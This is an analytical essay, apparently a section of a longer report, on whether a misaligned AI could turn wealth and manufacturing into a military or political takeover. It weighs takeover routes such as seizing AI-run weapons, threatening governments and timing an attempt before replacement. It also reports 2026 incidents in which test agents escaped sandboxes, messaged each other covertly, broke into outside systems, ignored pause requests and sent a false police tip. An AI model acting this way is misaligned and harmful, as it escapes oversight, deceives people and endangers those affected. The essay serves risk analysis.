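Chips are also a problem for the growth model's assumption that a stock of any size can grow at the same rate. Self-sufficient production needs at least one of each kind of factory in its supply chain, and an advanced chip factory can't be built at a hundredth of the usual size. Below some minimum size, an AI's industry has to trade with everyone else's, however good its robots are.

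Nanotechnology enthusiasts often pictured a fridge-sized home appliance that could make almost anything from a design file. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, a 2008 blog post from his debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might transform the world, the economist Robin Hanson asked why manufacturing should become so local and so general. In the 1970s people had wrongly expected everyone to share a few huge computers, and he thought others had learned too much from that mistake. Some costs favour larger or more specialised factories, while others favour smaller or more general ones. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output rises with its volume but its cost rises roughly with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Smaller plants, however, can deliver faster and escape regulation more easily. Hanson also noted that producers often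 don't know exactly how they achieve the quality they do.

Hanson's question applies to any story in which an AI builds a small, secret factory that can make everything. Such a factory would be easier to hide, but it would usually have higher costs per item than a large specialised rival, and so would grow more slowly. For the story to work, some technology must remove this disadvantage, and the author should name it.

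### Designs that need several rounds of testing

Critics of fast scenarios also object that physical products rarely work the first time. Someone has to build a version, run it until it fails, and change the design. AI can speed up the thinking between tests more easily than the building and testing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new robot needs 20 rounds of development, each with two weeks of design and six weeks of building and testing. People would take 160 weeks, or about three years. An AI that did the design work instantly would still take 120 weeks. To save more time, it would have to run many tests at once or use better simulation to reduce the number of rounds. Testing a thousand robots at once would quickly show how often parts fail in their first month, but not how they wear after three years. Engineers can use extra heat or heavier loads to make some of those later failures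 happen sooner, but these tests may miss others.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to Binder's one-year doubling time, which relies on methods that factories already use. The main exception is the capable, durable robot, which engineers still have to develop. The objection is stronger against his solar system and against molecular machines, where nearly all the parts would be new. It hardly affects scenarios that take ten years, because that leaves plenty of time for the tests.

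### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee thinks the chance of one within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly because they expect the technology to arrive in different ways. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. AI companies are eager to automate, and they could buy or replace suppliers that were not. Lee reasons from delivery robots and driverless taxis, which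 took years to spread after they worked.

Cotra also thinks AI may not need humanoid robots. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and simple robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She says it is hard to show that this route is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has calculated how long the research would take, so this route makes a short timetable harder to rule out but does little to show that one is likely. Yudkowsky's story of molecular machines also lacks this calculation.

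Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Both want to track how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots are. Cotra would also look for better hands and for machines, humanoid or not, doing a growing share of chip and power production without people. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. The 2026 shipment figures slightly support Cotra's view, but they don't cover repairs, and most of the robots do not yet do much useful work.

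Both forecasts concern an industry that companies would build openly and for profit, with help from governments, suppliers and millions of workers. An AI that started alone with a few billion dollars could own some robots and perhaps an assembly plant, but it would still have to buy chips and most of its parts from people who could refuse. It might do better to wait until companies had automated the supply chain for their own reasons and then try to take control of it. That route would depend on people putting AI systems in charge of the machines and on the AI controlling those systems, rather than on contracted factories growing into independent production.

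## Checking whether money and output would overcome states

An AI that owned factories, or controlled other people's, would still face governments with armies. The fifth step of the argument is that it could turn goods and workers into power those governments could not resist. This is a high standard, because a decisive strategic advantage requires being able to defeat the combined forces of the entire world. Karnofsky claims in Cold Takes that AIs could do this.

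Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a military takeover is unlikely. In his October 2026 essay, he writes that an AI would have to take control of existing arsenals, build its own, convince militaries not to fight back, or combine these approaches.

Only building an arsenal depends directly on money and manufacturing. To seize existing weapons, the AI needs a way to operate them, which depends on how much control militaries have given to AI systems. To make soldiers stand down, it needs to threaten their leaders or offer them something they want, and the soldiers have to obey those leaders. The AI could use money for both, for instance to pay bribes or finance a company that sells software to the army, but officers and politicians would still have to choose to cooperate.

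### Building an arsenal

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that a modest sum can buy military power. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day and that most of its expendable ones cost less than $1,000. At $1,000 each, that many drones would cost about $3.3 billion a year. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 had at most $3.45 billion in unfrozen funds, which would pay for about a year of drones at Ukraine's rate.

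A small company can also design a useful weapon quickly. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to make an attack drone for the US military. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

But Ukraine's drones have helped it hold a front, not defeat Russia, and it also fires thousands of air defence missiles and millions of artillery shells a year. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because every unmanned system there still needs at least one person to operate it. Soldiers told Steckler that pilots of the most common type take about three months to become even minimally effective. An AI that could fly the drones itself would not need those pilots, but it would first have to work out how to do so, which the Ukrainian and Russian armies are still trying to do. SpektreWorks was also selling to a government,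 so it didn't have to hide what it was making.

The supply of parts is another weakness. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world market, and a manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times" as much, because American rules limit Chinese components in weapons. An AI acting through an ordinary company could ignore those rules and buy the cheaper parts. It would then depend on China's willingness to sell, a dependence Ukraine has not fully escaped after years of trying.

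Even a government can struggle to turn money into weapons. In 2023, the US government launched Replicator to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds, most of them a model that costs roughly $100,000 and had done badly in Ukraine. Officials involved blamed the bureaucracy, because the armed services made Replicator use their existing contracts and a committee of officers chose the aircraft. An AI would have no such committee, which weakens Replicator's failure as evidence that an AI would struggle to turn money into weapons. But a shortage of factories also held Replicator back, and that would affect an AI as much as anyone else.

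Much larger forces would take time to build. Suppose the AI starts with an arms budget of $3.45 billion a year and doubles it every year, while all other military budgets stay at their 2025 levels. It would match US military spending after about eight years (log₂(954 ÷ 3.45) = 8.1) and the whole world's after nearly ten. If its industry instead doubled every 2.2 years, as in Binder's estimate for an automated economy whose people still consume part of its output, it would take about 18 years to match the US and 21 to match the world.

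States would probably expand their own production during that time. They could use the same robots, and they would start with far more factories. If their arms production doubled as quickly as the AI's, the AI would never catch up. To win by outproducing the major powers, the AI would need its industry to grow faster than theirs for years, and they would have to allow this.

Carl Shulman describes several ways AIs might take over, but he does not think stolen money would be enough. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of a 2023 interview, he says that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not build a military on the scale of a nation's. He suggests that AIs could use stolen money early on to pay people for small, quiet tasks. In his scenarios, military force comes later, from robots that people have built for their own reasons or from states that choose to help.

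### Equipment that people guard and operate

An AI with no army might try to take over an existing one. The US military has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. According to Steckler, people generally guard and operate this equipment, and most of it has no connection to the internet. He was one of hundreds of company commanders, and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control over the internet and the power grid.

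Today's military drones would not be much easier for an AI to seize. People fly most of them, and somebody has to switch on a small one or load a larger one onto a catapult. The military would have to replace much of its equipment with machines that don't yet exist before an AI could seize the force.

Steckler doubts that it will do so quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it almost four decades later. The Army took 12 years to introduce a new fitness test.

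Steckler also saw the problem firsthand. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with an older surveillance drone, the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Yet the Army kept pairing them until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the programme. He concludes that the military resists new methods but, once it adopts one, sticks with it even when it fails. That resistance would hinder an AI hoping for a rapid handover, but the military's stubbornness might help the AI if people discovered a fault in a system already in use.

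His testimony is strong evidence about the equipment of a present-day army, but weaker evidence about an army 10 or 20 years from now. Horses and floppy disks show only that old equipment can stay in use alongside new, since the military that kept the floppy disks also had stealth aircraft and satellite navigation.

Software is spreading through the military much faster than autonomous weapons are. The Pentagon uses its Maven system to find and process targets. An official told Steckler that Maven raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes a department moving aggressively to field AI. But *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) finds that visions of a superintelligence directing swarms of drones do not match reality in that service, and recommends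 using AI for simple, tedious tasks.

These accounts are compatible because an AI can advise people without being able to replace them. In the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If Maven could process 5,000 a day, then aircraft, munitions and human decisions limited the pace of the war, and faster analysis could not have removed those limits. A misaligned AI inside such a system could mislead the officers who rely on it and perhaps cause terrible harm, but it would still lack forces that knowingly obeyed it.

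### Militaries that come to depend on AI

Defenders of the takeover argument expect armies to change. Steckler says that in the most common version of the story, militaries build AI-controlled weapons themselves and AI then takes over those weapons. He cites a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of these views.

Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that armies might hand over control to AI despite the danger, because people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. She expects every country's military to eventually depend completely on AI for defence against the others' AI-run militaries. Developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so the American and Chinese ones might both be misaligned. They could then cooperate to remove both governments,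 even if they wanted different things afterwards.

Shulman says that if the AIs wait while people build robots and automated forces, the takeover could consist of a military disobeying its government's order. He thinks distrust between great powers could lead them to build such forces. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back, but when rivals are close behind, each may fear that waiting will leave it helpless.

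Steckler accepts part of this. He divides the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight. In a total war against an equal opponent, he expects political resistance to disappear early, the bureaucracy to speed up and military culture to give way. Limited factory capacity, scarce parts and the hardest technical problems would still hold the army back. Commanders would also refuse equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk. He thinks they would therefore favour large numbers of cheap, simple systems, most of them with human pilots, as Ukraine does. If he is right, war would at first lead armies to build many weapons that an AI could not easily seize.

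The larger machines are a greater concern. Steckler thinks systems such as the unmanned aircraft that accompany fighter jets will probably soon operate capably on their own, because they can carry bigger sensors and computers. The number of people still in command may then matter more than the number of machines. Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that soldiers can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. This limits the damage from a corrupt order at the top. If obedient machines replace the soldiers, nobody further down can stop such an order.

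Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of 5,000 aircraft would decide a war. If each aircraft has its own pilot, an AI has to deceive or bypass 5,000 people. If one pilot directs five aircraft, as in plans for "loyal wingman" drones, the AI has to deceive or bypass 1,000 people. If automated systems each direct 500 aircraft, the AI has to corrupt only ten systems, and it could corrupt them all at once if they ran the same software.

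Torges suggests that militaries copy some of their safeguards for nuclear weapons, which pose a similar danger. They could use cryptographic codes to confirm that orders are genuine, limit how much of the force any one system can reach, and require more than one person to approve its use. He thinks commanders will readily adopt the codes and the limits, which protect their own authority, but will often resist rules that let others overrule them. The measures commanders want are the ones that would help most against a misaligned AI, so the danger could be smaller than Cotra's picture of complete dependence suggests. These measures would help less if AI systems had designed them, and Shulman's scenario assumes that AIs have already corrupted the computers people rely on to check them.

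These scenarios show how competition could lead people to give up power that an AI could not buy. This is not evidence that money would be enough, since governments pay for the weapons and an AI with no money could take control if it ran the software. Whether people would give up that power depends on politics, and the evidence so far is mixed. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Steckler describes the wording as deliberately loose. In 2024, the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen delayed installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat.

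### A company that outgrows its rivals

Cotra also describes a threat from whichever company leads in AI. The top few companies have recently been within months of each other. She argues that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. Governments might then have to rely on the leader's AI to protect themselves from that same AI. The company could also keep its best systems to itself, and Cotra thinks it could plausibly use them to develop advanced weapons rapidly and threaten the US military.

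Cotra says this would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted, because the company could secretly train it to serve the chief executive. In the takeover argument, a misaligned AI would take the owners' place. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check both.

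In this case money does buy the computers, but the company's advantage comes from having better AI than everyone else, and it could lose that advantage by isolating itself for too long. In an online debate about whether a leading AI project could pull ahead of the world, a sceptic argued that a company refusing to sell its technology would give up revenue, fall behind in computing power and lose access to other people's inventions. To own most of the world's computing power, the project would already have to account for a large part of world spending, and would then resemble a coalition of states more than a company.

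The opponent replied that investors can support a company for several years without sales. They also argued that the leader could learn the rest of the world's secrets more easily than the world could learn the leader's, because thousands of firms cannot keep secrets as well as one. Both points are reasonable for a short period of very fast progress. But the opponent also doubted that a company could take over the world by selling products, however good. Long before then, a government would nationalise or tax it, or rivals would copy it.

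So the company needs to turn its lead into weapons before the state reacts, and the state starts with several advantages. It controls the territory where the company keeps its data centres and can send police there. Cotra's argument works only if AI improves so fast, and the improvement is so well hidden, that officials do not act while they still can, or if officials already depend on the company too much to act.

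### Bargaining with governments

An AI might also avoid a fight by making deals with governments. Shulman suggests that it could approach countries that are behind in AI, from outcasts such as North Korea to great powers such as China and Russia. It could offer them technology to catch up in exchange for control of buildings, workers and computers, and warn each country that someone else would accept if it refused.

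Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asks what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answers that the AI could give some benefits immediately and promise good treatment later, and that the promise might even be true. He judges the AI's chances of persuading a government by the record of the best human negotiators, whom he says a superintelligence would surpass. Patel offers Lyndon Johnson as an example. Johnson spent decades persuading segregationist politicians that he was on their side, then as president passed the civil rights laws they opposed.

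Johnson's backers, however, could check how he voted and expected to remain powerful if he won. An AI would be asking a ruler to accept a permanent rival inside the country. A dictator who has survived by removing possible rivals may be especially unwilling to do that, although one who expects to lose a war soon might take the risk.

Shulman also suggests that an AI that could kill most of a country's people might deter its government from destroying the data centres the AI ran on. Patel thinks governments would rather suffer enormous losses than lose all power. Shulman replies that leaders would have to choose between certain death now and an offer that might be genuine. He says such a threat alone would not let the AI take over everything, but would give it a lot of influence and hold off many countermeasures.

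Early nuclear history supports that narrower claim. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe or stop it from blockading Berlin. The bombs made it very dangerous to attack the United States, but they did not let it dictate Soviet policy. The same kind of threat would be more useful to an AI that only needed to be left alone while its industry grew.

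RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined the most extreme version of this danger, human extinction. It could not rule out that AI might cause extinction, but concluded that this would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, widely spread and adaptable. An AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help without realising what they were doing, and keep running after humans were gone. The process would probably also take long enough for people to notice and respond.

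These findings do not settle the fifth step, because an AI could take over without causing extinction, and its threats could work even if it could not kill everyone. But whether the AI can keep running without people matters for both takeover and extinction. An AI that still needed human power-station workers would destroy itself by carrying out a threat to kill everyone, and a government that knew this would have less reason to give in.

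Persuading a ruler may also not be enough. Steckler notes that subordinate forces would have to comply with an order to stand down. Officers who suspected that an AI had threatened or deceived their president might refuse, and the surrender would not bind other countries. Shulman says people strongly resist persuasion, and he treats it as one of several tools an AI would use together.

Shulman thinks an AI would need fewer human allies if it improved their weapons. In the Iraq wars, he says, American forces inflicted about 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. Patel objects that the Taliban and the Viet Cong beat the same superpower with old rifles. Shulman replies that the United States could destroy any fixed position in those wars, and failed because legal and moral limits kept it from suppressing everyone who resisted. An AI without those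 limits could watch people through billions of phones and cameras. This answer describes how an AI might keep control of a territory whose government had already surrendered, but it doesn't explain how the AI would force the surrender.

### Companies and conquerors

The best precedent for the money argument is the English East India Company. It began as a trading company in 1600 and came to rule much of India, largely by paying soldiers. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, its force of about 3,000 men defeated an army of about 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robert Clive, who had commanded at Plassey, expected this to bring in about £1.65 million a year after costs. The Company used such revenue to hire more soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. By about 1803 it had an army of around 200,000, most of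 them Indian.

This is close to the growth the takeover argument needs, with taxes in place of factories. Shulman and others also cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Another chartered company, the British South Africa Company, fought the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe in 1893. According to OODA Loop's *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready*, the company's side killed some 1,500 Ndebele in the opening battle with the help of five early machine guns and lost only a handful of British soldiers.

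Lists of small forces that conquered large countries leave out the small forces that failed. The American adventurer William Walker landed in Nicaragua in 1855, during a civil war, and made himself president the following year. Neighbouring states then joined forces to drive him out, with help from the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, whose business Walker had damaged.

| Case | Force at the start | Opponents | Local allies | State backing | Time taken |
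|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, from 1757 | About 3,000, some two-thirds of them Indian | About 50,000 at Plassey | A leading Bengali general and powerful bankers | Royal charter, navy ships and a regular regiment | 8 years to control Bengal's taxes; about 60 to dominate India |
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519 | About 500 soldiers | An empire of several million people | Tens of thousands of fighters from Tlaxcala and elsewhere | None at first; royal approval in 1522 | About two and a half years |
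| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, 1532 | 168 | An army in the tens of thousands | Factions from a civil war and peoples who resented Inca rule | Royal licence | One year to take the capital; 40 to defeat the last stronghold |
| British South Africa Company, 1893 | About 700 | Over 5,000 in the opening battle | African auxiliaries, included in the 700 | Royal charter | Months |
| William Walker in Nicaragua, 1855 | About 60 | A rival faction, then several neighbouring states | The faction that invited him | Brief US recognition | About a year to become president; driven out within another |

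Local allies did much of the fighting and sometimes decided the result. At Plassey, the general Mir Jafar had secretly agreed to betray his ruler and kept a large part of the army out of the battle. Shulman points out that most of those who overthrew the Aztecs were local people who hated Aztec rule, and that the Spanish later subjugated them too. This carries over well to an AI, which would also find divided countries, discontented groups and leaders who thought they could use it against an enemy. Its allies might realise too late that they had strengthened something worse than the enemy they feared.

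The invaders' other advantages are harder to reproduce. The Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men before smallpox killed a large share of Mexico's population during the war. The Ndebele could not build machine guns or buy as many as the company that invaded them, which had access to British suppliers. An AI ordering from today's manufacturers would get weapons that states can also buy, usually in larger quantities. To get a similar advantage, it would need inventions that nobody else had, which its money alone could not provide.

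Most of the conquerors also had the backing of a state or could call on one for help. The East India Company ran short of cash, and in 1773 the British government lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it in return. In 1857, much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the Company needed British troops to put down the revolt. The next year, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. The Company had hired hundreds of thousands of soldiers and ruled more people than lived in Britain, but it never became strong enough to refuse the state that had chartered it.

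## Checking whether the AI would try and whether others would stop it

The sixth step of the argument is that a misaligned AI that had become rich would try to take over instead of staying in business, and the seventh is that nobody would stop it in time. The East India Company faced a choice similar to the one in the sixth step. Its directors in London often objected to the wars their officers fought in India, because fighting was expensive and trade was profitable.

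### What an attempt has to beat

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for a takeover with its "best benign alternative", the most it could achieve for its own goals without attempting one. An AI faces this choice only if it can make long plans and stick to them, realises that takeover is one of its options, and cares about what happens in the world over a long enough period. For example, an AI told to bring coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer.

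Carlsmith lists five things that matter when an AI faces the choice of whether to try to take over: how good the alternative is, how much the AI would value success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If so, the AI need not worry about failure, and if it objects to killing people, it can pick a plan that kills nobody. Even a trivial goal might then be enough to motivate a takeover. In an example he takes from Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one.

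If success is uncertain, or only a few plans could work, the AI has to weigh what it might lose. Carlsmith suggests that even fairly crude training against deception might then deter it from the remaining plans. This matters for the money-and-factories argument because an AI that must spend years earning, hiring and building has no easy way to take over.

### A break-even chance of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, staying rich in a world run by people at 40, and failing and being deleted at 0. If an attempt has a chance p of success, it is worth 100p on average, so it beats staying rich only if p is above 40%.

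More generally, let S be the value of success, B the value of the best alternative, F the value of failure, and C the cost to the AI of doing things it dislikes. An attempt is worthwhile when pS + (1 − p)F − C is greater than B, so the break-even chance is

p = (B − F + C) ÷ (S − F).

| Case | S | B | F | C | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
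| The AI wants almost nothing that peace can give it | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ordinary business nearly satisfies its goals | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| It considers failure far worse than deletion | 100 | 40 | −100 | 0 | 70% |
| It dislikes what it would have to do | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60% |

Whether a misaligned AI would attempt a takeover depends most on how much it values the alternative, and nobody knows how much that would be. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed very close to zero, because such an AI would share almost no values with people. In that case, even a small chance of success would justify an attempt.

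People partly control whether an AI would try to take over. An AI that can't legally own anything, and that its developers would delete if they discovered its goals, has little to lose by breaking the law. If it could keep and spend what it earned honestly, it would have more to lose, but it would also have more money to use if it later decided to attempt a takeover.

An AI that doesn't try to take over now could also wait and try later. Suppose it values nothing but a takeover and would have a 30% chance of success today or an 80% chance in five years. If it has a 10% chance of being replaced each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years, so waiting gives it a 47% chance of success (0.59 × 80%), compared with 30% for trying now. If the yearly chance of replacement is 25%, waiting gives it only a 19% chance. AI companies often replace their best models within months, which would encourage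 a misaligned model under their control to act while it was still weak. An escaped AI could wait longer.

An AI might also take the early steps toward a takeover without having decided to attempt one. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might at first seek only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. An AI could build up a fortune for those reasons and consider a takeover only once it looked achievable.

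### Trade and conquest

War could destroy the factories the AI had paid for and turn its customers into enemies. Matthew Barnett makes a related argument in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He worries less than many others about AI takeover, partly because seizing power violently has drawbacks that gaining it lawfully does not. He also notes that almost no one else on Earth shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not overthrown him. He argues that history would contain far more violent takeovers if different values were enough to make powerful agents attack.

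Barnett would not much mind if AIs lawfully outcompeted people and ended up with almost all the wealth. But that outcome could still be an AI takeover as defined here, if people could never get power back. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect less violence, but weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes the idea that trade would protect people. He starts with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 of both. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of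 them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Trade therefore saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's land would save it more than that, even after subtracting the hours spent on the war, Freedonia would gain more from conquest than from trade. The principle assumes that both countries keep their land and people whatever happens. Yudkowsky gives two examples of what can happen when that assumption fails. People sent horses to glue factories once cars were cheaper, and Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

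His reasoning is sound, but it applies to an AI that no longer needs people and can easily take what they have. While an AI still depends on miners, chip engineers and power-station staff, it would lose far more by fighting them than by paying them. That changes once it is self-sufficient, so honest trading before then would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people who seem unambitious: nobody has offered them the universe, so their not having taken it is weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

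He also answers the suggestion that an AI with the whole solar system to use would leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. If an AI captured all the rest, leaving us our share would be like Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 out of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't do it unless he wants to. Because the share is so small, though, an AI with even a slight concern for people might let them live, although it could still keep all the power.

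Yudkowsky expects AIs to want more and more because companies profit from systems that don't give up on hard problems. He cites as early evidence OpenAI's o1 model, which found an unintended way to finish a security test when part of the test was broken. This is good evidence that training can make an AI persist at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that the AI would want to control everything, because an AI can be persistent in pursuing a small goal.

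### Rivals that might resist or cooperate

According to the balance-of-power objection, other AIs, companies and governments would join forces against an AI that tried to take over, because they would all lose if it won. Nicaragua's neighbours united against William Walker in the same way. The defenders would also start with far more computing power. If the AIs in the data centres on Epoch AI's list helped them, a newcomer that spent all the unfrozen Binance money on computers would have less than one computer for every 170 the defenders had.

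Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes that the other AIs might coordinate with the newcomer against humans. This seems most plausible for copies of a single model, which would have similar goals. AIs with different goals would have more to agree on before they could coordinate, though Cotra thinks similar training could make even rival countries' AIs misaligned in similar ways.

AIs planning a takeover together would first have to find each other, and an AI that proposed one would risk another AI reporting it. The risk grows with the number who know, as it does with hired workers who might go to the police. If each AI independently had a 5% chance of telling people, the chance that at least one of ten would tell would be about 40%. Copies of one model would not decide independently, so they might nearly all join or nearly all refuse.

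Each AI would also need to expect more from the attempt than from peace. Suppose the world is worth 100, the winners divide it equally, failure is worth nothing, and peace is worth 10 to each AI. Two AIs would then need more than a 20% chance of success, and five would need more than 50%. Ten would each get only 10 by winning, so they would have no reason to try. An alliance is more attractive if its members want different things and can all have most of what they want.

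Finally, each AI would need some assurance that the others would not turn on it after they won. People get this assurance from courts and from their need to deal with each other again. AIs might instead inspect each other's workings or jointly build a successor that served them all, but nobody has shown that rival AIs can do either reliably.

A misaligned AI may not need a full alliance with other AIs, though. If many of them simply declined to help the defenders, the defenders would lose most of their advantage in numbers.

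### How OpenAI's agents treated each other

The best evidence so far on cooperation between AI agents comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had separate tasks in a security test and were looking for answers to problems they could not solve. They were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave each other messages.

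The agents began to divide up the work and offer each other help, and some put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. Mills (2026) says in *Scoop* that hundreds of agents took part. The group was not well organised, and some agents got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause. Others refused to join because they considered the break-in wrong, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI does not describe any agent alerting a person.

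This shows that agents can start cooperating without anyone planning it, even when their tasks differ. But most of the activity came from copies of one model, and they had nothing valuable to divide, so it is weak evidence about AIs from competing companies with conflicting goals. It also partly supports both sides of the balance-of-power debate. Some agents resisted the group, but this did not bring in the people who could have ended the break-in. OpenAI found that its agents were too willing to accept instructions from each other, which would make them easy to recruit but also easy for an opponent to mislead.

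The incident provides little evidence about whether an AI would choose to take over. The agents were trying to pass a test. They also misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it, and many kept going for days after finding an answer that would have been accepted. Their efforts did not improve their scores. Carlsmith assumes an AI that judges its chances reasonably well, which these agents failed to do. An AI that made similar mistakes about a takeover might try when the odds were hopeless, which would be dangerous but would also warn everyone else.

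### How long people took to notice

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner meant that they did. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that it had reached a real company, while the newest stopped once it realised this. In one incident, the model needed a phone number for its task and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. It failed, but this is a small example of an AI seeking money without being told to.

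In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

| Incident | Earliest known activity | Company recognised it | Company told the public |
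|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 12 May (first messages); 11 July (break-in) | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Claude model files visa applications | May | Late September | 9 October |

The companies took weeks or months to understand what had happened, then acted within days. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May. The people who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not realise what it meant, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests. OpenAI says monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

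Victims have a mixed record of noticing intrusions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

These incidents were a small part of what the companies had to examine. Mills reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Some came from tests designed to provoke it, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the review was slower than the company wanted.

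### How governments responded

Other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details within three days of its announcement, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement.

Governments took longer to use their legal powers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's announcement.

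On 9 October, the White House's AI task force said that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Until then, its approach had officially been voluntary. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

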